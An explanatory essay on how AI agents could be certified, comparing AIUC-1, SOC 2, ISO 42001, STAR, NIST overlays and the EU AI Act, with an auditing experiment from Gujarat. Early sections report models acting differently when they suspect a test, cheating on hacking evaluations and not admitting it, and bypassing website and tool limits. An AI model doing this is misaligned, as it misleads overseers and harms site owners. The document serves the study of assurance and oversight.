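Unlike a firewall, which normally can't tell that it is in a laboratory, an agent's model may notice signs of a test, such as a nearly empty inbox or made-up names for every supplier. Upstox, an Indian financial site, reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning explicitly about whether it was in a test. When the model suspected that it was, it generally complied more with safety expectations, an effect Anthropic described as moderate. Anthropic thought it could still learn about important problems because it had improved its tests and used evidence from the model's internal workings and from pilot deployments.

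Even if an agent recognizes only some tests, the measured failure rate can be wrong. Suppose an agent makes a bad payment on 1% of the invoices it takes to be real and on none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, the assessor will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error around 0.1% without moving the estimate closer to 1%. Anthropic's other sources of evidence would help, but an outside assessor may not have access to them.

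An agent can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In all four incidents in which Claude got into outside systems, the test materials described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left Claude connected to the open internet. The tests were hacking exercises, so Claude's task was to break in. An agent may therefore behave more carefully than usual when it suspects a test, or less carefully when it thinks real systems are simulated.

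Agents may also cheat on the test. UK AISI counted how often five models went outside the scope of its hacking tests or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026). Common methods included searching the internet for ready-made solutions and probing the test software for leaked answers. The models didn't always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked them.

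UK AISI used another AI model to search for cheating and calls its figures lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. NIST, which searched its own older test records, gives a similar warning about its tool. UK AISI says it checks its published capability results by hand so that cheating doesn't distort them. A certifying laboratory would have to do the same, which would add skilled work to every round of testing.

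### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes what Claude did on real websites while the company was testing it or using it for its own work. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have.
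- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the four break-ins.

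The account lists cases but not how many times Claude used websites properly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Anthropic also chose to look for and publish these cases, and a company that reports none may not have looked.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less realistic. A laboratory that certified the invoice agent would face the same choice. Testing with a real bank account could send real money to the wrong place, while a simulated bank might be easier for the agent to recognize as a test.

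### Can hard limits replace predictions?

The same agent can be fairly safe with one set of permissions and dangerous with another. Suppose it makes ten wrong payments a day. If it can pay only accounts already on file, up to $500 each, it puts at most $5,000 a day at risk, and honest suppliers may return the money. If it can add new accounts and pay up to $50,000 at a time, the same ten mistakes could send $500,000 a day to strangers. The customer often sets these permissions, so a vendor's certificate for the agent may not cover the settings that most affect its risk.

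This also suggests the best reply to pessimism about certifying agents. A company needs to predict less of an agent's behavior if it can limit what the agent can do. The bank's rule against payments over $500 is ordinary software outside the model. It produces the same result for the same payment every time, and an assessor can read its code and try to break it. If the rule works and the agent can't change it, it blocks those payments even when an attacker controls everything the model does. Encouragingly, Anthropic found that models didn't break through its sandboxes in the runs it reviewed.

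A limit works only if it covers every way the agent could get the same result. Claude got around a limit on one tool by using link shorteners. Similarly, a cap of $500 per payment doesn't stop an agent from paying a $50,000 invoice in 100 parts, so the company also needs a daily cap. People can also set these limits wrongly, as they did with Anthropic's sandboxes.

An agent can still make wrong payments within its limits. A criminal who has broken into an approved supplier's billing system could send invoices for goods that never arrived. With a daily cap of $20,000, the company could lose $600,000 in 30 days if nobody compared payments with deliveries. The cap lets an insurer calculate the worst-case loss, but it doesn't make the agent better at recognizing fraud.

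Spending limits also don't protect information. An agent that reads the whole inbox and can answer suppliers' questions could tell one supplier what another charges. The company could stop the agent from sending email, but then a clerk would have to write to every supplier whose invoice has an error. Limits on actions can't prevent harm from inaction either. If the agent wrongly rejects a small supplier's invoices for two months, the supplier might not be able to pay its staff.

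Limits are harder to verify when agents hand work to one another. The invoice agent might ask a second agent to find a missing order, and that agent might ask a third to search a supplier's website. Each handoff should narrow the permissions, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several handoffs. An assessor could confirm that the invoice agent can't change a supplier's bank details itself without knowing whether it could get another agent to do so.

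## What do today's AI agent certificates test?

Companies can already buy a certificate for an AI agent. The most prominent is AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) presents as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". To award it, AIUC attacks the agent and records what happens. Most other schemes examine the company around the agent, so they provide little evidence of whether the invoice agent pays the right invoices.

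### What AIUC-1 covers

AIUC opened to the public in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. The lead investor, Nat Friedman, used to run GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that Friedman's customers had all been wary of GitHub's AI coding assistant, and that Friedman had spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance start-up.

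The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). The data and privacy domain covers leaks and the unauthorized use of customers' data for training. Security covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, safety covers harmful output, and reliability covers invented facts and unauthorized use of tools. The accountability domain requires a company to have named owners, a plan for failures and checks on its suppliers. The society domain covers misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or in ways that threaten national security.

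AIUC reviews the standard every quarter. Its January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Mindgard also mentions new controls for the servers that connect agents to other systems. A certificate lasts a year, so two agents with current certificates may have met different editions of the standard. A buyer should ask which edition the auditor used.

Certification takes most organizations four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the company's safeguards with the standard and helps it fix what is missing. It then runs technical tests, which it repeats every quarter, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman (2026), an audit firm that became the first authorized auditor in February, says that it collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. Other auditors have joined since. BSI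 offers to audit a company's policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get the certificate. KPMG has since had one of its own AI systems certified, and it also names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, whose products range from customer support to legal work and programming. The certificate costs five to six figures, depending on the size of the product. Kvist confirmed that range in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution interview in which Nathan Labenz, who had invested in AIUC, spoke to both founders.

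Companies differ considerably on what certification shows. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that certification validates that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says more modestly that the certificate shows an organization takes AI governance seriously and has put controls in place and tested them. This description is much closer to the wording of the requirements.

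### One requirement, from wording to test

AIUC illustrates its standard with an agent that tries to issue an unauthorized refund. The example comes from *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Under requirement D003, a company following the standard must restrict which tools the agent can use, limit the rate or size of its transactions, and log every tool call. Requiring human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

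Requirement D004 tests whether these safeguards work. According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, outside experts must evaluate the agent's tool calls at least every three months for unauthorized actions, access to restricted information, and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The evidence is a report of the risks they tested, their methods and findings, and the company's repairs.

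Suppose an agent may refund up to $100 on orders from the past 30 days. A tester could ask for $90 back on last year's order, claim to be a manager who has approved $400, or hide an instruction in the description of a damaged product. Say the agent pays out on four of 200 attempts. The company then adds a check outside the model that rejects refunds on orders older than 30 days, and the tester tries again.

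This copy of D004, which may not include the latest revision, doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so we can't tell from it whether four failures out of 200 is a pass. It calls for a test, a report and a record of repairs. The requirement on invented facts opens with nearly the same wording, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. In its refund example, AIUC says that the report should record the acceptance criteria and that the institution using the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two certified refund agents could therefore have met different thresholds, much as two companies with clean SOC 2 reports can have set themselves different deadlines.

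There is a decent argument against a fixed threshold. Labenz brought up *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which human attackers eventually got past essentially every defense. If AIUC allowed no successful attacks, either no agent would pass or AIUC would have to make the tests easier. Kvist replied on The Cognitive Revolution that there is no neat answer to when testing should stop. He described a few rounds per audit and said the market decides how much assurance is enough. That is candid, but companies that mostly want to get a purchase approved may settle for little assurance.

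AIUC could publish failure rates without setting a threshold, as Gray Swan does for the models on its tracker. Kvist described a report that shows business customers the test results and leaves the final decision to them. That helps customers who read the report, but there seems to be no public list of results for certified agents, so outsiders can't compare them or check whether they fail less often than other agents.

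Mindgard says the library has more than 5,000 scenarios, but that many are variants of the same attack and what matters is whether they suit the particular agent's tools. If 200 of them concerned refunds and the agent passed them all, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. A dishonest customer may also try something the 200 didn't cover.

Quarterly testing is still much better than yearly testing for software that changes this fast. But a vendor that switches models the day after a test could rely on the old result for three months. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its spending authority should lead to a targeted reassessment. A buyer would want the vendor's contract to require this too.

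It is also unclear what happens to an agent that fails a quarterly test; Mindgard found no published procedure or grace period. A buyer who checks the certificate in month eight needs to know whether a failure in month six would have ended it.

### Who decides what counts as the agent?

The AIUC-1 standard doesn't define "AI agent", as cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and setting the audit covers.

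For example, the invoice agent's vendor might sell one version that drafts payments for a clerk and another that sends them. It could get only the harmless drafting version certified and put the badge on the page that advertises both. A vendor could do something similar with SOC 2, but two versions of an agent can differ more than two versions of an accounting program. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor looked at, and to distrust a report that refers only to "the agent".

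AIUC could quickly fix part of this with the definition of an AI agent it proposed in its response to the Financial Stability Board. The response defines an agent as software that pursues a goal someone has given it and can choose, order and carry out actions with some autonomy. AIUC also said that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment has suitable controls, which is why the scope matters. Even with a definition, a vendor could still choose its safest agent for certification, so the certificate would have to state the scope where buyers can see it.

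### One company in four roles

The more serious criticism is of AIUC itself, which writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Security researcher Zack Korman argues, in Zeltser's summary, that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more companies pass, and it controls how hard it is to pass.

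The auditors are a limited check on this. The vendor chooses its auditor, as in SOC 2, and AIUC decides which firms may act as auditors. By contrast, a separate accreditation body usually oversees firms that certify companies against an ISO standard. An AIUC-1 auditor who thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to raise it with the company that authorizes the auditor's work. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise clients, and there is no evidence that it has been lenient with any of them. But AIUC helps clients fix their gaps before it tests them, so it is partly testing its own advice.

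The companies that AIUC certifies also help shape its standard. AIUC's other founder, Rajiv Dattani, told Labenz that agent builders tell AIUC which safeguards work well for them, and that AIUC uses this feedback when it writes the requirements. Builders can be expected to favor requirements they already meet, though it's hard to see how AIUC could write a good standard without talking to them. When KPMG announced its own certificate, it also joined the group that advises on the standard. That group consists mainly of security leaders at large companies, who buy agents and have reason to want strict tests. It had more than 60 of these leaders in February 2026 and more than 250 when KPMG joined.

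Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Do insured losses keep AIUC strict?

Kvist, one of the founders, responds to this comparison by saying that rating agencies had nothing at stake except trust, whereas AIUC loses money if it certifies bad agents that then cause insured losses. This is a serious answer, but its strength depends on how much AIUC would lose.

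Insurers, not AIUC, pay the claims from their own funds. Dattani explained in The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would work as a managing general agent, a business that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of an insurer. Mindgard names Beazley as one such insurance partner. AIUC's commission depends on the insurer's profit from the policies, so if losses are large, AIUC gets much less or nothing. There seem to be no published figures for how large the commission is.

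Suppose 100 companies each pay AIUC $100,000 a year for certification, and 20 of them also pay $100,000 each for insurance. AIUC collects $10 million in certification fees and, if its commission is 20%, $400,000 from the $2 million in premiums. If a certified agent then causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays for it and AIUC loses its $400,000 commission, or 8% of the damage. Refusing certificates to five doubtful applicants would cost AIUC $500,000 in fees. In that year, AIUC would do better to certify all five, even if one of them were certain to cause the loss.

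The founders' argument would be quite strong if insurance became the bigger business. If all 100 companies paid $500,000 in premiums, the same commission would be $10 million, and one bad year could cost AIUC as much as all its certification fees. The founders also say that large losses would drive insurers away and put AIUC out of business. That threat probably matters more than one year's commission, and it goes beyond anything a SOC 2 accountant faces from an ordinary client's breach. But it only works once claims have arrived and the insurer can trace them to poor certification.

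Many harms wouldn't produce a claim. Some certified companies may have no insurance policy, and Dattani himself thinks low-risk uses, such as writing media copy, may not need one. He also says insurers may not see smaller losses, because companies write them off. A supplier that goes unpaid for two months because an agent wrongly rejected its invoices may never sue.

At the other extreme, a very large loss can exceed a policy's limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the limits of AI policies at $9 million to $50 million each, against risks in the billions. Once a loss passes the limit, further damage costs the insurer and AIUC nothing more under that policy. Labenz, an investor and admirer, accepts that the market may not be able to insure the largest AI risks. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, has since proposed a separate insurer for the companies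 that build the most advanced AI, with their own money at stake.

So insurance gives AIUC the most reason to be strict about harms like the unauthorized refund, where the loss is measurable and a customer will complain. It gives AIUC the least reason to be strict in the society domain, where an agent might help someone attack a third party. This is also one of the domains where testing may be thinnest. Zeltser says documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society, and he advises buyers to check what testing was behind them.

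AIUC-1 still has some value. Someone other than the vendor attacks the agent four times a year, which is more than a buyer gets from any SOC 2 report. Zeltser concludes that buyers should treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, which seems right as long as they read it.

### The partnership with the AICPA

Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported on October 19, 2026 that the AICPA, the accountants' institute, had partnered with AIUC. The partners call the resulting certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations.

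For the invoice agent, SOC 2 would cover things like who can change the agent's code and how quickly the vendor closes a departed engineer's account. AIUC-1 would cover what the agent does when a supplier's invoice contains a planted instruction. A strong result on either is of limited use without the other, since an attacker who can rewrite the agent's instructions directly doesn't need prompt injection.

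A buyer has to check that the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate cover the same product. A vendor's SOC 2 report might cover its main accounting software, while its AIUC-1 certificate covers a newer payment agent that runs on different servers. Both documents would be accurate, but nobody would have examined the controls on the agent's servers.

The partnership also gives AIUC-1 some of the AICPA's standing. It may bring closer attention from a profession with ethics rules and peer review, which AIUC lacks. But peer reviewers examine accountants' work, so they won't necessarily judge whether AIUC's attacks were hard enough. AIUC also keeps its four roles. The AICPA has its own interest in the partnership, because a new kind of examination means new work for its members. It is promoting this one in the same year that it warned them about template SOC 2 reports.

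### The draft SOC 2 criteria for 2027

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Its draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some and add others, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). New points of focus cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in the data a model learns from). Others cover training data, the disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies can adopt them earlier.

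These additions could do a lot of good because so many vendors already get SOC 2 reports. An accountant who reads "prompt manipulation" in the criteria will probably ask about it, and a vendor that has never thought about it will have to find an answer.

A certificate may not involve any attacks on the agent, because the vendor still writes its own controls. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor writes "the security team reviews a weekly report of suspicious prompts". The accountant picks ten weeks, finds ten signed reviews, and concludes that the control worked. The accountant would find the same signed reviews even if the software that produces the report missed nine out of ten planted instructions. To discover this, someone has to plant instructions and count how many the software misses. The vendor could make that test a control but doesn't have to.

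### ISO 42001 and STAR for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. It is closely related to ISO 27001. An auditor would check whether the invoice agent's vendor has assessed the risk of wrong payments, put someone in charge of it and reviewed the results, but wouldn't have to test the agent on any invoices.

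That limit is deliberate, since Schellman, which sells both certificates, recommends ISO 42001 for the organization and AIUC-1 for particular agents. Zeltser also tells buyers to look for both. The argument for ISO 42001 is that a vendor with a working management system should notice a failing agent sooner, even after replacing the model that a laboratory tested. This is plausible, but many of the ISO 27001 holders in the British survey lacked some very basic controls, so it would be optimistic to assume that an AI management system reliably leads to well-behaved agents.

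ISO 42001 addresses a less useful question for buyers than AIUC-1 does, but its audits are more independent. An international committee writes the standard, independent firms do the audits, and accreditation bodies check those firms.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, runs a public registry called STAR, where cloud providers post security assessments. At one level of its AI version, STAR for AI, a company answers a questionnaire about its own AI controls. Another level adds outside certification built around ISO 42001. On June 30, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to the registry so that businesses can find providers of certified agents.

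A public registry improves on badges because a buyer can confirm that a certificate exists without asking the vendor. Anyone can also read the questionnaire answers and object if they are false. But a listing is only as reliable as the examination behind it, and a hurried buyer may not notice whether a company just answered a questionnaire or paid someone to test its agent. The alliance also isn't a neutral judge of AIUC-1, because it helped develop the standard.

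### NIST writes controls but doesn't certify

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to encourage common technical standards for agents, including standards for security and identity. It is also writing control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of systems. It has planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents working together. These could explain, for example, how to apply least privilege when one agent hands part of its task to another.

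NIST doesn't issue certificates for any of this, and Zeltser notes that its existing AI risk management framework has no direct route to certification. The overlays could still end up in certificates, because FedRAMP's traditional baselines draw on the same catalog. Mindgard thinks NIST is the organization most likely to produce a rival to AIUC-1, and that its backing would strongly influence federal agencies. NIST also earns no certification fees, so it could set a strict requirement without losing customers. It would still need somebody to test whether agents met it.

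### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Unlike these voluntary schemes, the European Union's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU. The assessment is a documented check that the system meets the act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Paying suppliers probably isn't a high-risk use, even if the agent handles large sums.

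The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already need safety approval. So for now, buyers of most agents have no assessment under the act to rely on.

Even then, the provider will do the assessment itself in most cases. Outside bodies will mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval. Because the act requires providers to test high-risk systems, and a false declaration can lead to a fine, a self-assessment offers more assurance than a claim on a vendor's website, but less than an outside test.

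The requirements are also vague. The act calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Unless a technical standard gives a number, a provider whose hiring agent resists 95% of prompt injections would have to decide for itself whether that is appropriate. According to Mindgard, the AIUC-1 certificate overlaps with the act's requirements but doesn't by itself demonstrate compliance.

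Of these schemes, only AIUC-1 has someone outside the vendor test the agent's behavior, and that tester has the most direct interest in selling certificates.

| Scheme | What it covers | Is behavior tested? | Who tests or checks | How often | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent, in a scope the vendor chooses | Yes, with simulated attacks | AIUC tests; an auditor reviews evidence | Tests every quarter, audit every year | The standard and the names of certified companies |
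| SOC 2, with the draft 2027 criteria | A company's own controls | Only if the company makes it a control | An accountant | Usually every year | Usually a badge or a short summary |
| ISO 42001 | A company's AI management system | Not required | An accredited certification firm | Usually yearly checks, renewal after three years | That the certificate exists |
| STAR for AI | A company's AI controls | Not at the basic level | The company itself, or an outside certifier | Depends on the level | Registry entry and questionnaire answers |
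| NIST agent overlays | Nothing; they are guidance | Users decide | No certifier | No set schedule | The controls |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system | Yes | Usually the provider itself | Before sale and after a substantial change | An entry in an EU database for most listed uses |

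## What would make an AI agent certificate reliable?

An assessor must be able to fail an agent without losing business, which is hard when the vendor pays the assessor, as it does under AIUC-1. The certificate also needs a claim narrow enough for someone else to check, and a rule for when that claim stops holding. The best evidence on assessors comes from factories in India, where researchers changed who hired the auditors and measured the effects.

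### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, which measures their emissions on three visits. The rules contained safeguards that people now propose for AI assessors. Auditors needed relevant degrees, teams had to requalify every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable.

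Plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped measurements. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke, but 59% actually did.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different way of choosing and paying auditors, which the researchers tested with the regulator. They picked 233 of 473 plants at random, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $960) per audit from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the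 most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third earned 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of reports falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more accurately at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement came from the arrangement, not from hiring better people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

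The researchers changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the result. A scheme that copied only the rechecks might not get the same result.

More checking may not be enough on its own. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers more than doubled the number of government inspections at another random group of plants. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly, apparently because the extra inspections seldom led to costly penalties.

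### How far does it carry over to AI?

J-PAL thinks similar reforms would probably work in other audit markets. This seems right for false reports, since an AI vendor that hires its own assessor creates much the same temptation as a factory that hires its own auditor. Four differences between the two markets make the claim less certain beyond false reports.

A private certification body can only withdraw its certificate, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and had cut off water or electricity at almost 10% of plants in the year before the experiment. Plants also had no rival audit system, but an AI vendor that was assigned a strict assessor could buy a different certificate. Random assignment would therefore work only if large buyers, insurers or a government insisted on the scheme that used it. 3ie, which published the study, credits the reform partly to courts that were already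 supervising pollution control and to industry's agreement that the old audits weren't working. There is no sign of such agreement among AI vendors.

Rechecking is also harder. Two people who measure the same smokestack with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but a second team that gets past an AI agent's defenses with a new attack hasn't shown that the first team lied. Recheckers could rerun a sample of the first team's recorded trials, which would expose invented results. They would need a preserved copy of the agent, because a vendor can change it in less than a week.

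Duflo and colleagues expect less benefit at Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors are mostly nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect. Some AI evaluators are more like those institutions than like the small private firms in the experiment.

Someone also has to fund the central pool. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy as possible sources. They don't recommend any of them because there is little evidence on which works best. The extra cost in Gujarat was modest, about $580 per plant per year, including the rechecks.

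### Penalties for false claims

An honest assessor can still receive false information from the vendor. In the United States, the main civil law against lying to get federal money is the False Claims Act. A company that makes a false claim for payment, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The law also covers people who cause someone else's false claim, so it could apply to an assessor who signs a report on tests that never took place. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which matters because they are often the only people who know the claim is false.

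Suppose a vendor saves $300,000 by inventing test results and then sells its agent to an agency for $2 million. If a court counts the whole price as the loss, the vendor owes three times that, or $6 million. With a 4% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $240,000, which is less than the vendor saved. If random rechecks raise the chance to 20%, the expected penalty rises to $1.2 million. Large penalties and random rechecks are each much more effective when combined.

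Individuals can face criminal charges as well. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, accusing her of misleading federal agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform and its compliance with FedRAMP requirements. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture.

The False Claims Act protects only government money, so a private buyer would have to rely on its contract or on consumer protection and fraud law. These laws are easiest to enforce against precise statements. A prosecutor would struggle to disprove "our agent operates safely", but could check whether a vendor ran 3,000 trials on a named version.

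### How much does the assessor take on trust?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about an AI company. The auditor believes most of what the company says at the lowest level, but at the highest it assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Access | Main evidence | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
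|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months of outside tests; the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; incident records; staff | Repeats of some company tests; a check that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
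| 3, high | All models, decisions and relevant staff, for several years | Direct observation of major training runs and releases | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Also hardware and buildings, with unannounced inspections | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests and several independent teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

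The cost figures are the researchers' loose guesses. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor could become very confident that the company's safeguards are poor. Buyers may misread these levels the way they misread those of Common Criteria.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research had done some early assessments at roughly level 1, using outside queries, some non-public documents and, at most, one staff interview. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits at AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing, but no published audit seems to carry one of the level labels.

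Assessors' access may be improving. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent assessors with access much like an employee's. It recommends that these assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

The levels apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI, not to individual agents. A level 2 audit of the company behind the invoice agent's model could show a buyer whether that company follows its own safety procedures, but not whether the agent's vendor connected the model to the bank correctly. As with the levels, an agent's certificate should state which facts the assessor checked and which it accepted from the vendor.

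### When the assessor uses AI too

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a problem that didn't arise in Gujarat. If an assessor uses one AI agent to check another and both run on the same family of models, the checker will tend to overlook the same things as the agent it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

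| Grade | Who controls the assessor | What its AI shares with the agent | How far the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account, which it could invent |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the operator could rewrite |
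| 2 | A separate organization that the vendor pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show |
| 3 | An outside party appoints and pays it and can enforce its access | No AI components in common, and a separate route to the data | Secure hardware also proves which software made the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, because a single weakness can produce a false result. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can't score above 1 in the middle column.

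In their worked example, which is similar to the invoice agent, a procurement agent compares orders, invoices and delivery records, and an internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family. Suppose each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of the checker's misses have a cause that also affects the first agent. The checker then catches only about 9.9% of what the first agent missed. If the team reports 60% of those, the audit reveals about 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed.

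That figure applies to planted instructions that hide a mismatch and duplicate invoices with a changed payee. The audit misses every case in which an operator rewrites the log or the two agents secretly cooperate, because ordinary logs wouldn't show either.

Adding more checkers from the same family helps very little. The chance that all of *k* such agents miss a fault is

*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*^*k*

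where *g* is the chance of a shared failure and *q* is the chance that an agent misses the fault for its own reasons. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but *g* stays the same. In this example *g* is 9%, so even a hundred checkers would let through 9% of faults. Using several vendors' models helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

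In a better arrangement, an outside firm uses a different vendor's model, an ordinary program to match the documents, and tamper-evident logs. The researchers calculate that this would reveal at least 77.3% of missed faults of every kind. But they chose their inputs rather than measuring them, and with other plausible inputs the 5.9% figure could be anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. Because the overall grade is the lowest of the three, an internal team with a different model and excellent records gets a 1, yet by the researchers' calculation it does better than an audit that scores 2 in every respect. A certificate should therefore print all three grades.

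Nobody has yet tried the protocol on a working agent. The only outside application is by a company that checks published records, and the company graded itself. The exercise revealed that its software had cut off files from 74 of the 3,413 web addresses in its register because of a size limit. A record of such a file can be signed and witnessed but still be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander now want every important record to come with a statement of what it covers.

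### A model certificate

The following hypothetical certificate applies these ideas to an agent that pays a midsize company's invoices.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On ordinary invoices, the agent pays the wrong amount or account less than 0.16% of the time (95% confidence) |
| Exact versions | Agent build 4.2.1; one dated model version with fixed settings; digital fingerprints of the instructions and of all four tools |
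| Permitted actions | Read invoices, orders and delivery records; request payments to accounts that the customer approved at least 30 days ago. It can't edit orders, add accounts or write its own emails |
| Spending limit | $500 per payment and $20,000 per day, enforced by the bank |
| Attacker assumed | An outsider who can send invoices and has practiced on a private copy of the agent, but not a dishonest employee |
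| Ordinary trials | 3,000 invoices new to the vendor, from 12 companies' records; one wrong payment |
| Attack trials | Six testers, ten days, 2,400 attempts; nine wrong payments within the bank's limits and none beyond them |
| Outside the scope | Leaks of suppliers' prices; invoices that the agent wrongly rejects or pays late |
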